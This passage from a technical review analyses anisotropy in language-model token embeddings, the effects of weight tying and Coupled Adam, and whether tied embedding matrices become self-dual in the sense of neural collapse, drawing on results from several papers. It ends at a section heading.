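A small shift remained under Coupled Adam, and it grew with model size and the amount of data. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspected that weight tying caused it but did not test this. The algebra supports them, because the output gradients can't move the mean under Coupled Adam. Apart from rounding errors, only gradients from the input role can move it, and these reach the output matrix only if the weights are tied. In the largest model, the remaining relative mean was 0.14, which corresponds to a mean cosine of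 about 0.02. The output role combined with ordinary Adam had produced a much larger shift.

They also trained the embeddings of the 125-million-parameter model by gradient descent with momentum, after searching for a suitable learning rate. The relative mean stayed between 0.01 and 0.02, as the theory predicts. The loss after 20 billion tokens was 3.00, compared with 3.03 for ordinary Adam and 2.97 for Coupled Adam.

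### What the shift does in a tied model

An output matrix can drift in this way because the loss does not depend on its mean. Once Adam has moved the mean, the output gradients do not bring it back. In the three-token example, the shift by (0.5, 0.5) raises the mean cosine from 0.47 to 0.79.

In a tied model, every input vector also contains the shift. The first layer normalises its input, so a large common component shrinks the part that identifies the token. That part is 71 percent as long as the whole normalised vector when |c| = 1, and 32 percent as long when |c| = 3. These figures ignore the positional vector that some models add.

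The layers can compensate for much of this. A linear map turns the common component into the same offset for every token, which a bias can cancel, and larger weights can restore the scale of the rest of each vector. The model then loses roughly one of its d dimensions. The common component may even be useful. If it is still present at the last layer, it adds the constant c · s_j to the logit of each token j, which could help a model without an output bias favour common tokens.

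Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested how such a component affects a single layer by adding the same random vector to all the inputs of a BERT layer with random weights and varying the vector's length. Short vectors had little effect. As the vector grew longer, the attention scores moved away from zero and attention concentrated on fewer positions. The output states were always slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. A large shift in a shared matrix could therefore affect attention from the first layer on, although a trained layer, unlike a random one, can adapt to it.

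The input role should also limit the drift, because if a shift makes the inputs less useful, gradients from that role will oppose it. An untied output matrix receives no such gradients. A tied matrix should therefore be more anisotropic than an untied input matrix but less so than an untied output matrix.

### Comparing tied and untied models

The first half of this prediction agrees with surveys of released models. Guha computed the cosines between token embeddings in dozens of open models and found that the models fell into two groups. In one, the mean cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all the models had tied embeddings. In the other, the cosines clustered tightly around zero.

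Tying does not separate the two groups perfectly. Some untied models were in the first group, and a few tied models, including some Gemma models, were in the second, although Gemma 7B was the most extreme member of the first. Models in the second group also tended to have wider vectors, so width or some other consequence of size could explain part of the difference.

*Kronecker Embeddings* reports similar measurements for the input embeddings of six models.

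| Model | Matrices, as listed in the paper | Length of mean vector | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | Tied | 2.18 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Tied | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Tied | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Tied | 21.99 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-32B | Untied | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Untied | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The two untied models have the lowest mean cosines, but they are also much larger than the first three models in the table.

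These surveys compare matrices that play different roles. An untied model uses its input matrix only to represent input tokens, and the vectors in that matrix start out random and nearly perpendicular and change slowly during training. A tied model uses one matrix for both input and output, and Lopardo and colleagues found that this matrix is more like an output matrix. A higher mean cosine in tied models therefore shows that their input embeddings are more crowded, but not that tying made the output embeddings drift more.

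*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* found a lower average cosine similarity in tied matrices, which fits the second half of the prediction, about untied output matrices.

Untied output matrices can drift. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, trained models with 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, with and without tying. In the untied models, the mean output embedding moved far from zero at the higher learning rates unless the researchers constrained it.

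*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) is the main source for the claim that tying causes anisotropy. According to Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, Machina and Mercer found that large Pythia models are more isotropic than similar models and attributed this to the absence of tying. But small Pythia models are untied too, so if the result holds only for the large ones, something besides tying must contribute. Model families also differ in data, initialisation and optimiser settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of tying.

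### The GPT-OSS-120B outlier

*Kronecker Embeddings* describes GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as about 60 times as anisotropic as the next model in its comparison. This figure is the ratio of the lengths of the two models' mean vectors, 21.99 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The paper excludes SmolLM2-135M from the ratio as the smallest and least-trained model. Including it lowers the ratio to about 10.

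The length of the mean vector is little evidence of the angles between token vectors unless their lengths are also known. The mean cosine of GPT-OSS-120B is only 0.05, less than half that of Llama-3.2-1B and a ninth of SmolLM2's. Its mean vector has a length of 21.99, so if its token vectors are all about equally long, each has a length of nearly 100. A small group of very long vectors could also produce these figures. Either way, most of its token vectors do not point in a common direction.

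*Kronecker Embeddings* suggests that tying, a large vocabulary and long training may together have pulled the vectors in one direction. It lists the model as tied, but OpenAI's release appears to contain separate input and output matrices. If so, the paper measured an untied input matrix, and tying can't explain the long mean vector. The outlier is therefore not good evidence that tying crowds token vectors.

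### Anisotropy in hidden states

Godey and colleagues' evidence concerns hidden states, not embedding matrices, although their title seems to contradict Machina and Mercer's directly. To test whether hidden states become anisotropic only because of rare tokens, they measured the mean cosine between hidden states in models that build their inputs from characters or bytes. These models should be much less affected by rare-token drift.

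All five of these models had clearly anisotropic states in at least one layer. The three that used only characters or bytes for both input and prediction seemed even more anisotropic than the others. In three speech models (wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper), the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Several vision transformers were anisotropic too, and they read image patches, so they have no table of input tokens to tie.

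Godey and colleagues propose that self-attention itself causes the crowding. Each attention head uses dot products to compare a query vector from one position with key vectors from others. In saved checkpoints of a BERT model, the average query and the average key drifted along the same line during training, in the same direction in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late ones. Both patterns make the dot products larger in magnitude, which lets attention focus on a few positions. The hidden states could acquire a common component as a by-product.

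There is good evidence that self-attention contributes to anisotropy, but calling anisotropy "inherent" is too strong, because one vision transformer, MiT, had isotropic states and another, ViT, had a low mean cosine in all its layers. The experiments on queries and keys show that the drift and the sharper attention develop together, but they don't show that one causes the other.

These results rule out tying as the only source of anisotropic hidden states. They leave open whether tying makes an embedding matrix anisotropic, and whether a shift in that matrix makes the hidden states more anisotropic. Anisotropic hidden states could also cause the shift in the matrix, since rare tokens drift only if the context vectors have a nonzero average to drift away from.

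*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) supports the idea that a few directions dominate training in both tied and untied models. The researchers studied saved checkpoints of ten models, including the untied Pythia and the tied OLMo-1B and SmolLM2. For each model and layer, they used early hidden states to find the few directions in which the states varied most, then compared the gradients along these directions with those along an equal number of perpendicular ones.

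Early in training, the gradients usually had much more energy per dimension along the main directions than along others, often at least ten times as much. Removing these directions also made the gradients more isotropic than removing the same number of others. Both effects were generally weaker late in training, and Bernas and colleagues infer that anisotropy mostly forms early.

They also tracked how much each token's embedding moved between later checkpoints. In Pythia and SmolLM2, rarer tokens moved more, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. This is consistent with Adam taking larger steps for rare tokens, but Bernas and colleagues attribute it to the confinement of common tokens. In two EuroBERT models the correlations were much weaker, at about −0.2 and 0.1. The same patterns occur with and without tying, though these comparisons don't isolate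 its effect.

### Does reducing anisotropy improve performance?

Coupled Adam most clearly improves the token vectors themselves. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared the cosines between word vectors with human similarity ratings. In their 760-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, Coupled Adam raised the average correlation from 0.03 to 0.58. In the largest model, where the shift had been smaller, the correlation rose from 0.54 to 0.67. A large common component makes all cosines high and obscures the differences between them. Anyone comparing words with these vectors can remove most of this component by subtracting the mean, without retraining the model.

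The benefits for prediction are much smaller. Gating helped rare tokens without improving overall perplexity. Coupled Adam reduced the loss of the 125-million-parameter model by 0.06. In the models with over a billion parameters, however, it increased the loss by about 0.015 on the smaller datasets and reduced it by at most 0.002 on the larger ones. Those were single runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

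Even the larger gains may not come from isotropy. Coupled Adam also changes how fast the model learns the embeddings of rare and common tokens, which could affect the loss by itself. In the experiment with gradient descent, the embeddings were slightly more isotropic than with Coupled Adam but the loss was higher, which suggests that the gains may have another cause.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk also varied the learning rate of the embeddings under Coupled Adam. Iso ranged from 0.97 down to 0.01, while the loss stayed between 2.97 and 2.99. Iso fell because higher learning rates made the vectors longer. The token vectors never became crowded, as the relative mean never exceeded 0.06, which corresponds to a mean cosine of less than 0.004. The stable loss therefore does not prove that anisotropy is harmless.

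Reducing the shift does help keep training stable. Since the average logit is m · h, a long mean vector aligned with the context vectors makes all logits large. Computers round larger numbers more coarsely, so the shift can change the token probabilities, which it would not do in exact arithmetic. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but rounding its logit to 128 lowers this to 0.091.

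The simplest remedy from Stollenwerk and colleagues is to subtract the mean output embedding from every output embedding after each training step. In an untied model, this leaves the predictions and all other parameters unchanged, apart from rounding. In a tied model, that is no longer guaranteed because the subtraction also changes the input embeddings, but they report that the results with tying were quite similar.

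Stability was measured as the average amount by which the loss at each of the seven learning rates exceeded the lowest loss. For the largest untied model, centring reduced this from 0.412 to 0.061. Logit soft-capping, which squeezes logits into a fixed range but leaves the embeddings anisotropic, reduced it to 0.073. Large logits therefore seem to be the immediate problem, and reducing anisotropy is one of several ways to prevent them.

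Bernas and colleagues cite two 2024 papers that favour keeping anisotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff controlled isotropy during training and found that preserving or increasing anisotropy often improved performance on later tasks. Mickus and colleagues argue that perfect isotropy can conflict with the objective of a linear classifier, because the classifier works best when the vectors of each class form a tight cluster.

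## Is a tied matrix self-dual in the sense of neural collapse?

A tied matrix need not be self-dual, meaning that its vectors line up with the centred class means. In a simplified model, self-duality follows from the training objective when every context has one correct next token and all tokens are equally common. Natural text meets neither condition, and tying can turn the vectors further from those means because they also serve as input embeddings.

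### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described neural collapse in image classifiers in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The layers of these networks turn each image into a vector h, and a final matrix scores h against one vector per class. Language models have a similar final step, in which the classes are the tokens and the class vectors are the output embeddings.

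Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven standard image datasets. They continued long after the networks had classified practically all the training images correctly. Four regularities developed in this late phase:

- **Variability collapse:** the vectors h of all images in a class move onto their class mean.
- **Equal angles:** the centred class means become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest possible for that number of vectors.
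- **Self-duality:** the class vectors of the final matrix line up with the centred class means, up to one common scale factor.
- **Nearest mean:** the network chooses the class whose mean is closest to h.

With three classes in two dimensions, the centred means point in directions 120 degrees apart. If they have length 1, their coordinates can be (1, 0), (−0.5, −0.87) and (−0.5, 0.87), and each pair has a cosine of −0.5. For C classes, the cosine is −1/(C − 1), and the arrangement needs C − 1 dimensions. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

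To show that the angles are equal, one has to check how much they vary, not just whether their average cosine is −1/(C − 1). Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, points out that any centred set of equally long vectors has this average, because the vectors add up to zero.

### Conditions that language breaks

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions under which researchers normally expect neural collapse and explains why language modelling meets none of them. Its examples come from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

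| Condition | Language modelling |
|---|---|
| At most d + 1 classes | 29,233 tokens, with vectors of 64 to 1,024 coordinates |
| Equally many examples per class | About 16,000 examples per token on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000 |
| The same label for the same input | Over half the sequences begin "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continue with a comma |
| Training past zero error, towards zero loss | Most models train for a few epochs at most |

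A space of d dimensions can hold at most d + 1 vectors at equal angles to one another, so equal angles limit the number of classes. This limit doesn't rule out self-duality, because any number of output embeddings can line up with their class means. Self-duality depends more on the other conditions.

### Deriving self-duality

The usual derivation leaves out the layers and lets training choose every context vector directly, as if it were a parameter. This simplification is called the unconstrained features model. In the version that Abrahao uses, training minimises the average cross-entropy over N positions plus a penalty on the length of all vectors:

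(1/N) Σ_i (−ln p_i) + (λ/2) (Σ_k |u_k|² + Σ_i |h_i|²)

Here p_i is the probability of the correct token at position i, u_k is the output embedding of token k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Let y_ki (1 or 0) and p_ki be the target and the model's probability for token k at position i. At a minimum, the output gradient of u_k, averaged over all positions, balances the penalty, so

λ u_k = (1/N) Σ_i (y_ki − p_ki) h_i

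The output embedding is therefore a sum of contexts, weighted by the model's remaining error. The weights are positive for contexts that precede k and negative for all others. The only penalty this equation requires is the one on u_k, so it also holds for an untied model with real layers if training minimises this objective and has reached a stationary point. Adding the equations for all tokens gives zero on the right, so the output embeddings average to zero.

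If each context has one correct next token, then for fixed output embeddings the loss plus the penalty on h_i has a single minimum, whose location depends only on that token. This produces variability collapse, in which all contexts that precede the same token get the same vector, their class mean m_k.

Suppose also that all V tokens are equally common and that the model gives every wrong token the same small probability ε, as it does in the equal-angle arrangement. The correct token then lacks a probability of (V − 1)ε, and the equation becomes

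λ u_k = (1/V) [(V − 1) ε m_k − ε Σ_{j≠k} m_j] = ε (m_k − m̄)

where m̄ is the average of all class means. Every output embedding is its centred class mean multiplied by ε/λ, so the output layer is self-dual.

Three tokens with one context each are enough to check this. Suppose the output embeddings of "Barack", "Obama" and "the" have length 2 and point 120 degrees apart, and each token's context vector equals its output embedding. The correct token then has a logit of 4 and the others have −2, so ε is about 0.0025. The sum for "Barack" is as follows.

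| Context before | y − p for "Barack" | Context vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 2ε | (2, 0) | (4ε, 0) |
| Obama | −ε | (−1, 1.73) | (ε, −1.73ε) |
| the | −ε | (−1, −1.73) | (ε, 1.73ε) |

The products sum to (6ε, 0), and a third of this is (2ε, 0). With λ = ε, the equation gives u = (2, 0) for "Barack", as it should.

### Unequal frequencies and ambiguous contexts

If some tokens are more common than others, the subtracted part gives more weight to the class means of frequent tokens and of tokens that the model often confuses with k, instead of averaging all class means equally. The output embedding of k therefore tilts away from the class means of those tokens and aligns only approximately with the centred class mean of k.

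Ambiguity has a deeper effect. Suppose context j makes up a share π_j of all positions, and token k follows it in a fraction q_jk of cases. Then

λ u_k = Σ_j π_j (q_jk − p_jk) h_j

m_k = Σ_j π_j q_jk h_j / Σ_j π_j q_jk

The class mean weights each context by how often k follows it, while the output embedding weights it by the model's remaining error. After a model has learned that a comma follows "Once upon a time" three-quarters of the time, this context counts heavily in the comma's class mean but hardly at all in its output embedding. With clean, balanced labels, all contexts of a token have the same remaining error, so the two weightings agree.

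Ambiguity also prevents variability collapse. The model predicts from h alone, so contexts with different next-token probabilities need different vectors, even when the same token follows them. A comma, for example, follows many such contexts.

Abrahao puts a number on the necessary spread for a pair of tokens. Let D be the average squared distance between the contexts that precede either token and their joint mean. Then

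D ≥ 16 q̄ (1 − q̄) I / R²

where q̄ is the average probability of the first token given that one of the two comes next, I is the information that the context provides about the choice, and R is an upper limit on the distance between the two output embeddings. If both tokens are equally common, the context almost settles the choice and R is 2, D must be at least about 0.69.

The proof covers only pairs, and the bound allows each token's contexts to collapse onto their own mean. Spread alone does not rule out self-duality either, because self-duality depends on the averages.

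### The same step for a tied matrix

In a tied model, the gradient of the shared vector s_k also includes the part from the input role. Setting the whole derivative to zero gives

λ s_k = (1/N) Σ_i (y_ki − p_ki) h_i + r_k

r_k = (1/N) Σ_i J_kiᵀ Σ_c (y_ci − p_ci) s_c

Here J_ki is the Jacobian of h_i with respect to the input embedding of k, and the extra term r_k is the contribution of the input role. This is not a published theorem, but it follows from the chain rule, assuming an ordinary squared-length penalty on S.

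Even with clean, balanced labels, when the first term points exactly along the centred class mean, s_k points along it only if r_k is zero or lies on the same line. In the example above, the output role alone gave (2, 0) for "Barack". If r_k/λ were (0, 1) and nothing else changed, the shared vector would be (2, 1), about 27 degrees from the centred class mean. Tying therefore does not imply self-duality, and can work against it.

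The extra term can also vanish. In the collapsed three-token example, the gradient of the loss at each context vector lies along that vector. A final RMSNorm with equal gains fixes the length of the context vector, so a gradient in that direction has no effect on the earlier layers or the input embeddings. A tied model whose layers could produce these context vectors would therefore also be self-dual. With real layers and ambiguous text, there is no reason to expect the term to vanish exactly.

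The early gradient measurements by Lopardo and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the input role could matter. The gradient from the input role was about 0.43 times as long as the gradient from the output role, so adding it could turn the output gradient by at most about 25 degrees. The angle could be very different for a single token.

### A matrix that is both tied and self-dual

If both relations held, a token's input embedding would point, after centring, towards the average vector of the contexts that precede it. The input embedding of "Obama" would then point in roughly the same direction as the context vectors from which the model predicts "Obama". The layers would have to turn that embedding into a vector that predicts whatever follows "Obama".

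The input embedding would describe a token by the text that precedes it, which is an odd starting point for a model that has to predict what comes next. Pairs such as "am" and "is" would start far apart.

Equal angles would cause a more serious problem. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each pair of vectors would have a cosine of −1/49,999, so all the vectors would be nearly perpendicular. "Dog" would be as far from "cat" as from "of". In a tied model, this would also be true of the input embeddings, so the layers could not use closeness between vectors to treat similar words alike.

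Trained embeddings do place similar words close together, so one of the assumptions must fail. The weak assumption is that the labels are symmetric, with one correct token for each context and all tokens equally common. Such labels contain no information about which tokens are alike, but in natural text different tokens can follow the same context.

### Geometry from shared contexts

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, replaced the single correct token with the set of tokens that follow each context in the training text. They still treated the context vectors as free variables and penalised both factors, then let the penalty λ shrink to zero as a substitute for training ever longer.

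In this limit, the logits split into two parts. One part stays finite and reproduces the frequencies, so if tokens a and b both follow context j, their logits differ by ln(q_ja/q_jb). The other part grows without bound and separates the tokens that follow a context from those that never do. It does not depend on how often each token follows, and it eventually determines the directions of all the vectors.

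This growing part depends on a table F with one row per token and one column per distinct context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context and 0 if not. Zhao and colleagues proved that the growing part takes the direction of a matrix L. For each context, L gives all tokens that follow it the same logit, which is at least 1 higher than the logit of every other token. L has the smallest sum of singular values of all matrices that meet these conditions, because penalising both factors amounts to penalising that sum.

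The singular value decomposition writes L as A Σ Bᵀ. The columns of A describe patterns among tokens, those of B describe patterns among contexts, and the diagonal matrix Σ gives the strength of each pattern. The directions of the vectors then follow from

output embeddings: A Σ^½, one row per token

context vectors: B Σ^½, one row per context

up to a rotation of both and a common scale. Finding L is expensive for large vocabularies, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it by subtracting from each column of F its own average. They proved that this is exact in symmetric cases and gave a test that can confirm it in others.

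This example has four tokens and four contexts. "Dog" and "cat" both follow "she fed the" and "a furry", only "of" follows "a cup", and only "to" follows "wants". The centred table passes the test, so we can calculate the predicted vectors exactly. They are shown below, rounded to two decimals.

| Tokens | Output embedding | Contexts before them | Context vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, cat | (0.63, 0) | she fed the; a furry | (0.80, 0) |
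| of | (−0.63, 0.71) | a cup | (−0.40, 0.71) |
| to | (−0.63, −0.71) | wants | (−0.40, −0.71) |

"Dog" and "cat" get the same direction because they follow the same contexts, while "dog" and "of" have a cosine of −0.66. The output layer is nevertheless almost perfectly self-dual. The average of the four class means is (0.20, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0.60, 0) for "dog" and (−0.60, 0.71) for "of". Their cosines with the corresponding output embeddings are 1 and 0.9997. Self-duality is therefore compatible with similar vectors for similar words, which rule out only the equal angles of neural collapse.

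### Frequencies and the class mean

The same theory predicts that self-duality can fail. Suppose three equally common contexts are each followed by a different pair of tokens from a set of three. For this case, Zhao and colleagues proved that the output embeddings are separated by equal angles. Each context vector points along the sum of the embeddings of the two tokens that follow it, which here is 60 degrees from each of those embeddings.

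Let "Barack" follow the first context 90 percent of the time and "Obama" 10 percent. "Obama" and "the" share the second context in the same proportions, as do "the" and "Barack" the third. All three tokens are then equally common. If the output embedding of "Barack" points along (1, 0), its two contexts point along (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Its class mean is

0.9 × (0.5, 0.87) + 0.1 × (0.5, −0.87) ≈ (0.5, 0.69)

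This is 54 degrees from the output embedding, and by symmetry the angle is the same for the other two tokens. If each context's positions had been split evenly between its two tokens, the class mean would have been (0.5, 0) and would have aligned perfectly with the output embedding. Uneven frequencies break self-duality here because, in the limit, they affect the class mean but not the direction of the output embedding.

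### Evidence from small models

Zhao and colleagues compared their predictions with a four-layer transformer that they trained on about 400 distinct contexts from TinyStories, with a vocabulary of 104 words and vectors of length 128. They trained it until the loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest value that the ambiguity of the data allows. The learned similarities among words and among contexts had nearly the same pattern as the predicted ones. Verbs such as "go", "eat" and "sing" were close together, as were adjectives such as "clever", "fat" and "furry". The contexts "boy named Timmy. Timmy" and "kid called Lilly. She" also had similar vectors.

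*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) treats the singular vectors of the centred table as candidate concepts. For sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", the strongest vector separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. With larger vocabularies, single concepts were usually hard to interpret, but combinations of them picked out groups such as past-tense verbs.

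Zhao and Thrampoulidis also treat neural collapse as a special case. When each context has one correct token and all tokens are equally common, the singular values of the centred table are all equal, so no concept stands out and the equal-angle arrangement results. If half of the classes instead have ten times as many examples as the rest, most singular values are either 3.16 or 1, and one is 2.35. The largest values correspond to distinctions among the common classes, and the 2.35 corresponds to the distinction between common and rare classes. The model learns distinctions with larger singular values first, although the proof of this order uses squared error instead of cross-entropy.

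It is less clear whether such structure lasts throughout training. According to Abrahao, *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) found that in artificial languages, semantic structure appeared early and then gave way to the symmetric arrangement. Abrahao found that in checkpoints of real models, differences between token categories also peaked early and then shrank, but partly recovered in four of six Pythia sizes and in OLMo-2.

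### Does the theory cover tied weights?

The objective in both theoretical papers includes output embeddings and context vectors but no input embeddings. It therefore describes only the matrix's output role, and it applies to a tied model only if the layers can produce the ideal context vectors from input embeddings taken from the same matrix.

The "dog" and "cat" example shows how this can fail. The theory gives both tokens the same direction because they follow the same contexts. In a tied model, they would then also be nearly indistinguishable as inputs, making it difficult for the layers to predict "barked" after one and "purred" after the other. The term r_k would push their vectors apart. Very flexible layers might be able to use the small differences that remain in the finite part of the logits, but the theory treats context vectors as free, so it doesn't account for how difficult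 this would be.

The other assumptions are hard to meet even for untied models. The vectors must have about as many coordinates as there are tokens, but the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B is 31 times as large as its width. Training must reach the lowest possible loss, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that current large models do not reach it. Letting the penalty shrink to zero is only a heuristic for gradient descent in this problem, and the effect of Adam is an open question.

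Zhao and Thrampoulidis suggest that a narrower model keeps only the d strongest concepts, and a preliminary experiment with squared error supports this. They also found meaningful word groups in GPT-2's tied output matrix. The predicted kind of structure can therefore occur in a shared matrix, but we can't tell from GPT-2 alone how much of it comes from the matrix's output role.

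## Do trained language models reach self-duality?

Trained language models do not seem to reach self-duality. The most direct measurements come from Wu and Papyan, who found that output embeddings did not align with the centred class means and that larger models were no better aligned. Their models almost certainly used tied input and output embeddings, so self-duality can be weak even when the matrix is shared. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of tying.

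### How to measure alignment

Wu and Papyan trained small versions of GPT-Neo, an open model similar to GPT-2, on the TinyStories collection. They combined six widths from 64 to 1,024 with five depths from 1 to 12 layers, which gave 30 architectures with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They trained each architecture for 1, 3 and 10 epochs, with weak and with strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero.

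To find the class means, they ran each trained model over the whole training text, about 470 million positions. They added the context vector at each position to a total for the token that came next, then divided each total by the number of times that token occurred. This gave 29,233 class means. They centred these means by subtracting their unweighted average, so rare and common tokens counted equally.

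For each token t with output embedding u_t and class mean m_t, the measure of self-duality is the cosine

c_t = u_t · (m_t − m̄) / (|u_t| |m_t − m̄|)

where m̄ is the average of the class means. In a self-dual model every c_t is 1.

Uniform duality concerns how much these cosines vary. Wu and Papyan measured this variation by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. Two invented sets of cosines for the three-token vocabulary show how the measures can disagree.

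| Barack | Obama | the | Average cosine | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.23 |

The first set has perfect uniform duality, although every output embedding is 78 degrees from its class mean. The second is much closer to self-duality but less uniform.

### Results across model sizes

The average cosine rose with longer training but showed no meaningful trend with width or depth. It was also almost unrelated to validation loss, the loss on stories the models had not trained on. Wu and Papyan concluded that their models did not reach self-duality.

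Uniform duality improved with width and training, and it correlated somewhat with lower loss. But it did not improve with depth, since the cosines varied more in deeper models. Wu and Papyan acknowledge that its link with scale and performance is therefore weak.

Part of the improvement with width may come from having more dimensions. Suppose each output embedding mixes the direction of its class mean with a random vector, so that its cosine with the class mean averages about 0.3 at every width. The random part would give the cosines a standard deviation of about 0.11 at width 64 but only 0.03 at width 1,024. The coefficient of variation would fall from about 0.37 to 0.09, even though the output embeddings were no closer to their class means on average.

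The cosine may also understate how well the two sets of vectors match. Wu and Papyan centred the class means but not the output embeddings, which can share a large common component that has no effect on the predictions. If this component were as large as in Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk's smallest model trained with ordinary Adam, the average cosine would be at most about 0.57, even if the output embeddings lined up perfectly with the class means after centring. The common component can also change the value of uniform duality, though not its definition.

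Rare tokens also complicate the average cosine, which gives every token equal weight. TinyStories uses a child's vocabulary of about 1,500 words, so many of the 29,233 tokens must be rare. The class mean of a token that occurs only a few times depends heavily on those few contexts.

### Twenty-one runs of one architecture

The comparison across sizes can't separate alignment from everything else that makes a larger model better. Wu and Papyan therefore trained 21 copies of a two-layer model of width 768, each for one epoch with weak weight decay. The copies differed only in the order of the training data.

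For each property, they calculated R², the share of the variation in validation loss that a straight-line fit accounts for. They then shuffled the pairing of measurements and losses 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a correlation as strong. The table compares these results with the trends across sizes. "Even spread" refers to class means whose directions are spread evenly over a sphere, which is possible even when there are too many tokens for the angles between all the class means to be equal.

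| Property | Trend across sizes | R² in the 21 runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability collapse | Improved, more with width than depth | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| Equal lengths of class means | Improved | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| Equal angles | Worsened | 0.22 | 0.032 |
| Even spread | Improved | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Self-duality | No trend with width or depth | 0.32 | 0.006 |
| Uniform duality | Improved with width, worsened with depth | 0.00 | 0.98 |
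| Nearest mean | Mostly improved | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Self-duality now correlated clearly with validation loss and uniform duality did not, reversing the earlier pattern. Wu and Papyan suggest that model capacity may explain the earlier correlation for uniform duality, and that self-duality may be a subtle sign of how well a model of a given size generalises.

Both results can be true because differences between sizes can hide a relationship that exists within each size. Suppose three runs of a narrow model have average cosines of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34 and losses of 1.52, 1.50 and 1.48. Three runs of a wide model have the same cosines but losses of 1.22, 1.20 and 1.18. R² is 1 within each width but only 0.01 over all six runs, because width changes the loss far more than alignment does.

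Uniform duality can show the opposite pattern, correlating with loss across widths but not among models of the same width. This can happen if greater width both lowers the loss and makes the cosines more uniform.

The evidence from the 21 runs is limited. Testing seven properties makes a chance finding more likely, and a strict correction would lower the usual significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, which the result for self-duality only just meets. With so few runs, the 95 percent interval for its R² is roughly 0.03 to 0.64, while uniform duality could have an R² of up to about 0.19. The runs also don't show that alignment lowers the loss, since a data order that happens to train the model better could improve both alignment and loss.

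### Were these models tied?

Wu and Papyan do not discuss tying, but they list the settings of their largest architecture. The list contains no entry for tying, and the Hugging Face implementation of GPT-Neo that they used ties the matrices by default. The sizes they report also fit a single matrix. GPT-Neo's full vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, including those that never occur in TinyStories, which gives these parameter counts:

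| Architecture | With one shared matrix | With two matrices | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 1 layer | 3.4 million | 6.6 million | 3.4 million |
| Width 1,024, 12 layers | 205 million | 256 million | 205 million |

The models' sizes and the default setting together make it almost certain that all these models had tied embeddings. The sizes alone would not be enough to show this, because some parameter counts leave out the output matrix.

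Because the input and output embeddings share a matrix, the weak alignment applies to both. But the study has no untied models, so it can't show how tying affected the alignment, if at all.

### Measurements on BERT and RoBERTa

*Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT and the similar model RoBERTa with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reduce gender bias. In these models, a word's class mean is the average context vector at positions where that word is the one to be filled in. Xu and colleagues treated the word embedding matrix as the output matrix, which is appropriate only for tied models.

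The table gives the standard deviation of the cosines, not divided by the average, before and after debiasing, for 425 gender-related words and for the whole vocabulary.

| Original and debiased model | Gender-related words | Whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and Mabel | 0.096 → 0.070 | 0.056 → 0.064 |
| BERT and ASE | 0.063 → 0.056 | 0.062 → 0.049 |
| BERT and BEC | 0.062 → 0.056 | 0.050 → 0.047 |
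| RoBERTa and FairBERTa | 0.066 → 0.038 | 0.065 → 0.036 |
| RoBERTa and Mabel | 0.062 → 0.058 | 0.060 → 0.061 |

The cosines for gender-related words became more uniform in every pair, which Xu and colleagues interpret as closer alignment between the word embeddings and the class means. For a sixth pair, BERT and Adept, the reported standard deviation falls from 1.317 to 0.074. The first figure is probably an error, because cosines lie between −1 and 1 and their standard deviation can't be that high.

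A small standard deviation is not evidence of alignment. The cosines between random vectors with 768 coordinates, the width of these models, have a standard deviation of about 0.036, the same as FairBERTa's over the whole vocabulary. FairBERTa's embeddings could therefore be unrelated to its class means. Predicting words from the nearest class mean scored 0.000 in FairBERTa, compared with 0.647 in RoBERTa. Without the average cosine, these measurements can't show whether any of the models is close to self-duality.

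The score also depends on the text used to measure it. For gender-related words, the same BERT model scored 0.096 on the text used for Mabel and 0.062 on the text used for BEC. This difference is larger than the one debiasing made in most pairs.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a penalty on this standard deviation for gender-related words. On StereoSet, where a score of 50 means no preference for stereotyped answers, the penalty lowered Mabel's score from 56.9 to 55.4 and ASE's from 57.3 to 56.4. The penalty may be useful for reducing bias, but it is smallest when the cosines are equal, whatever their value, including zero, so this result is not evidence that self-duality helps.

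### Larger and untied models
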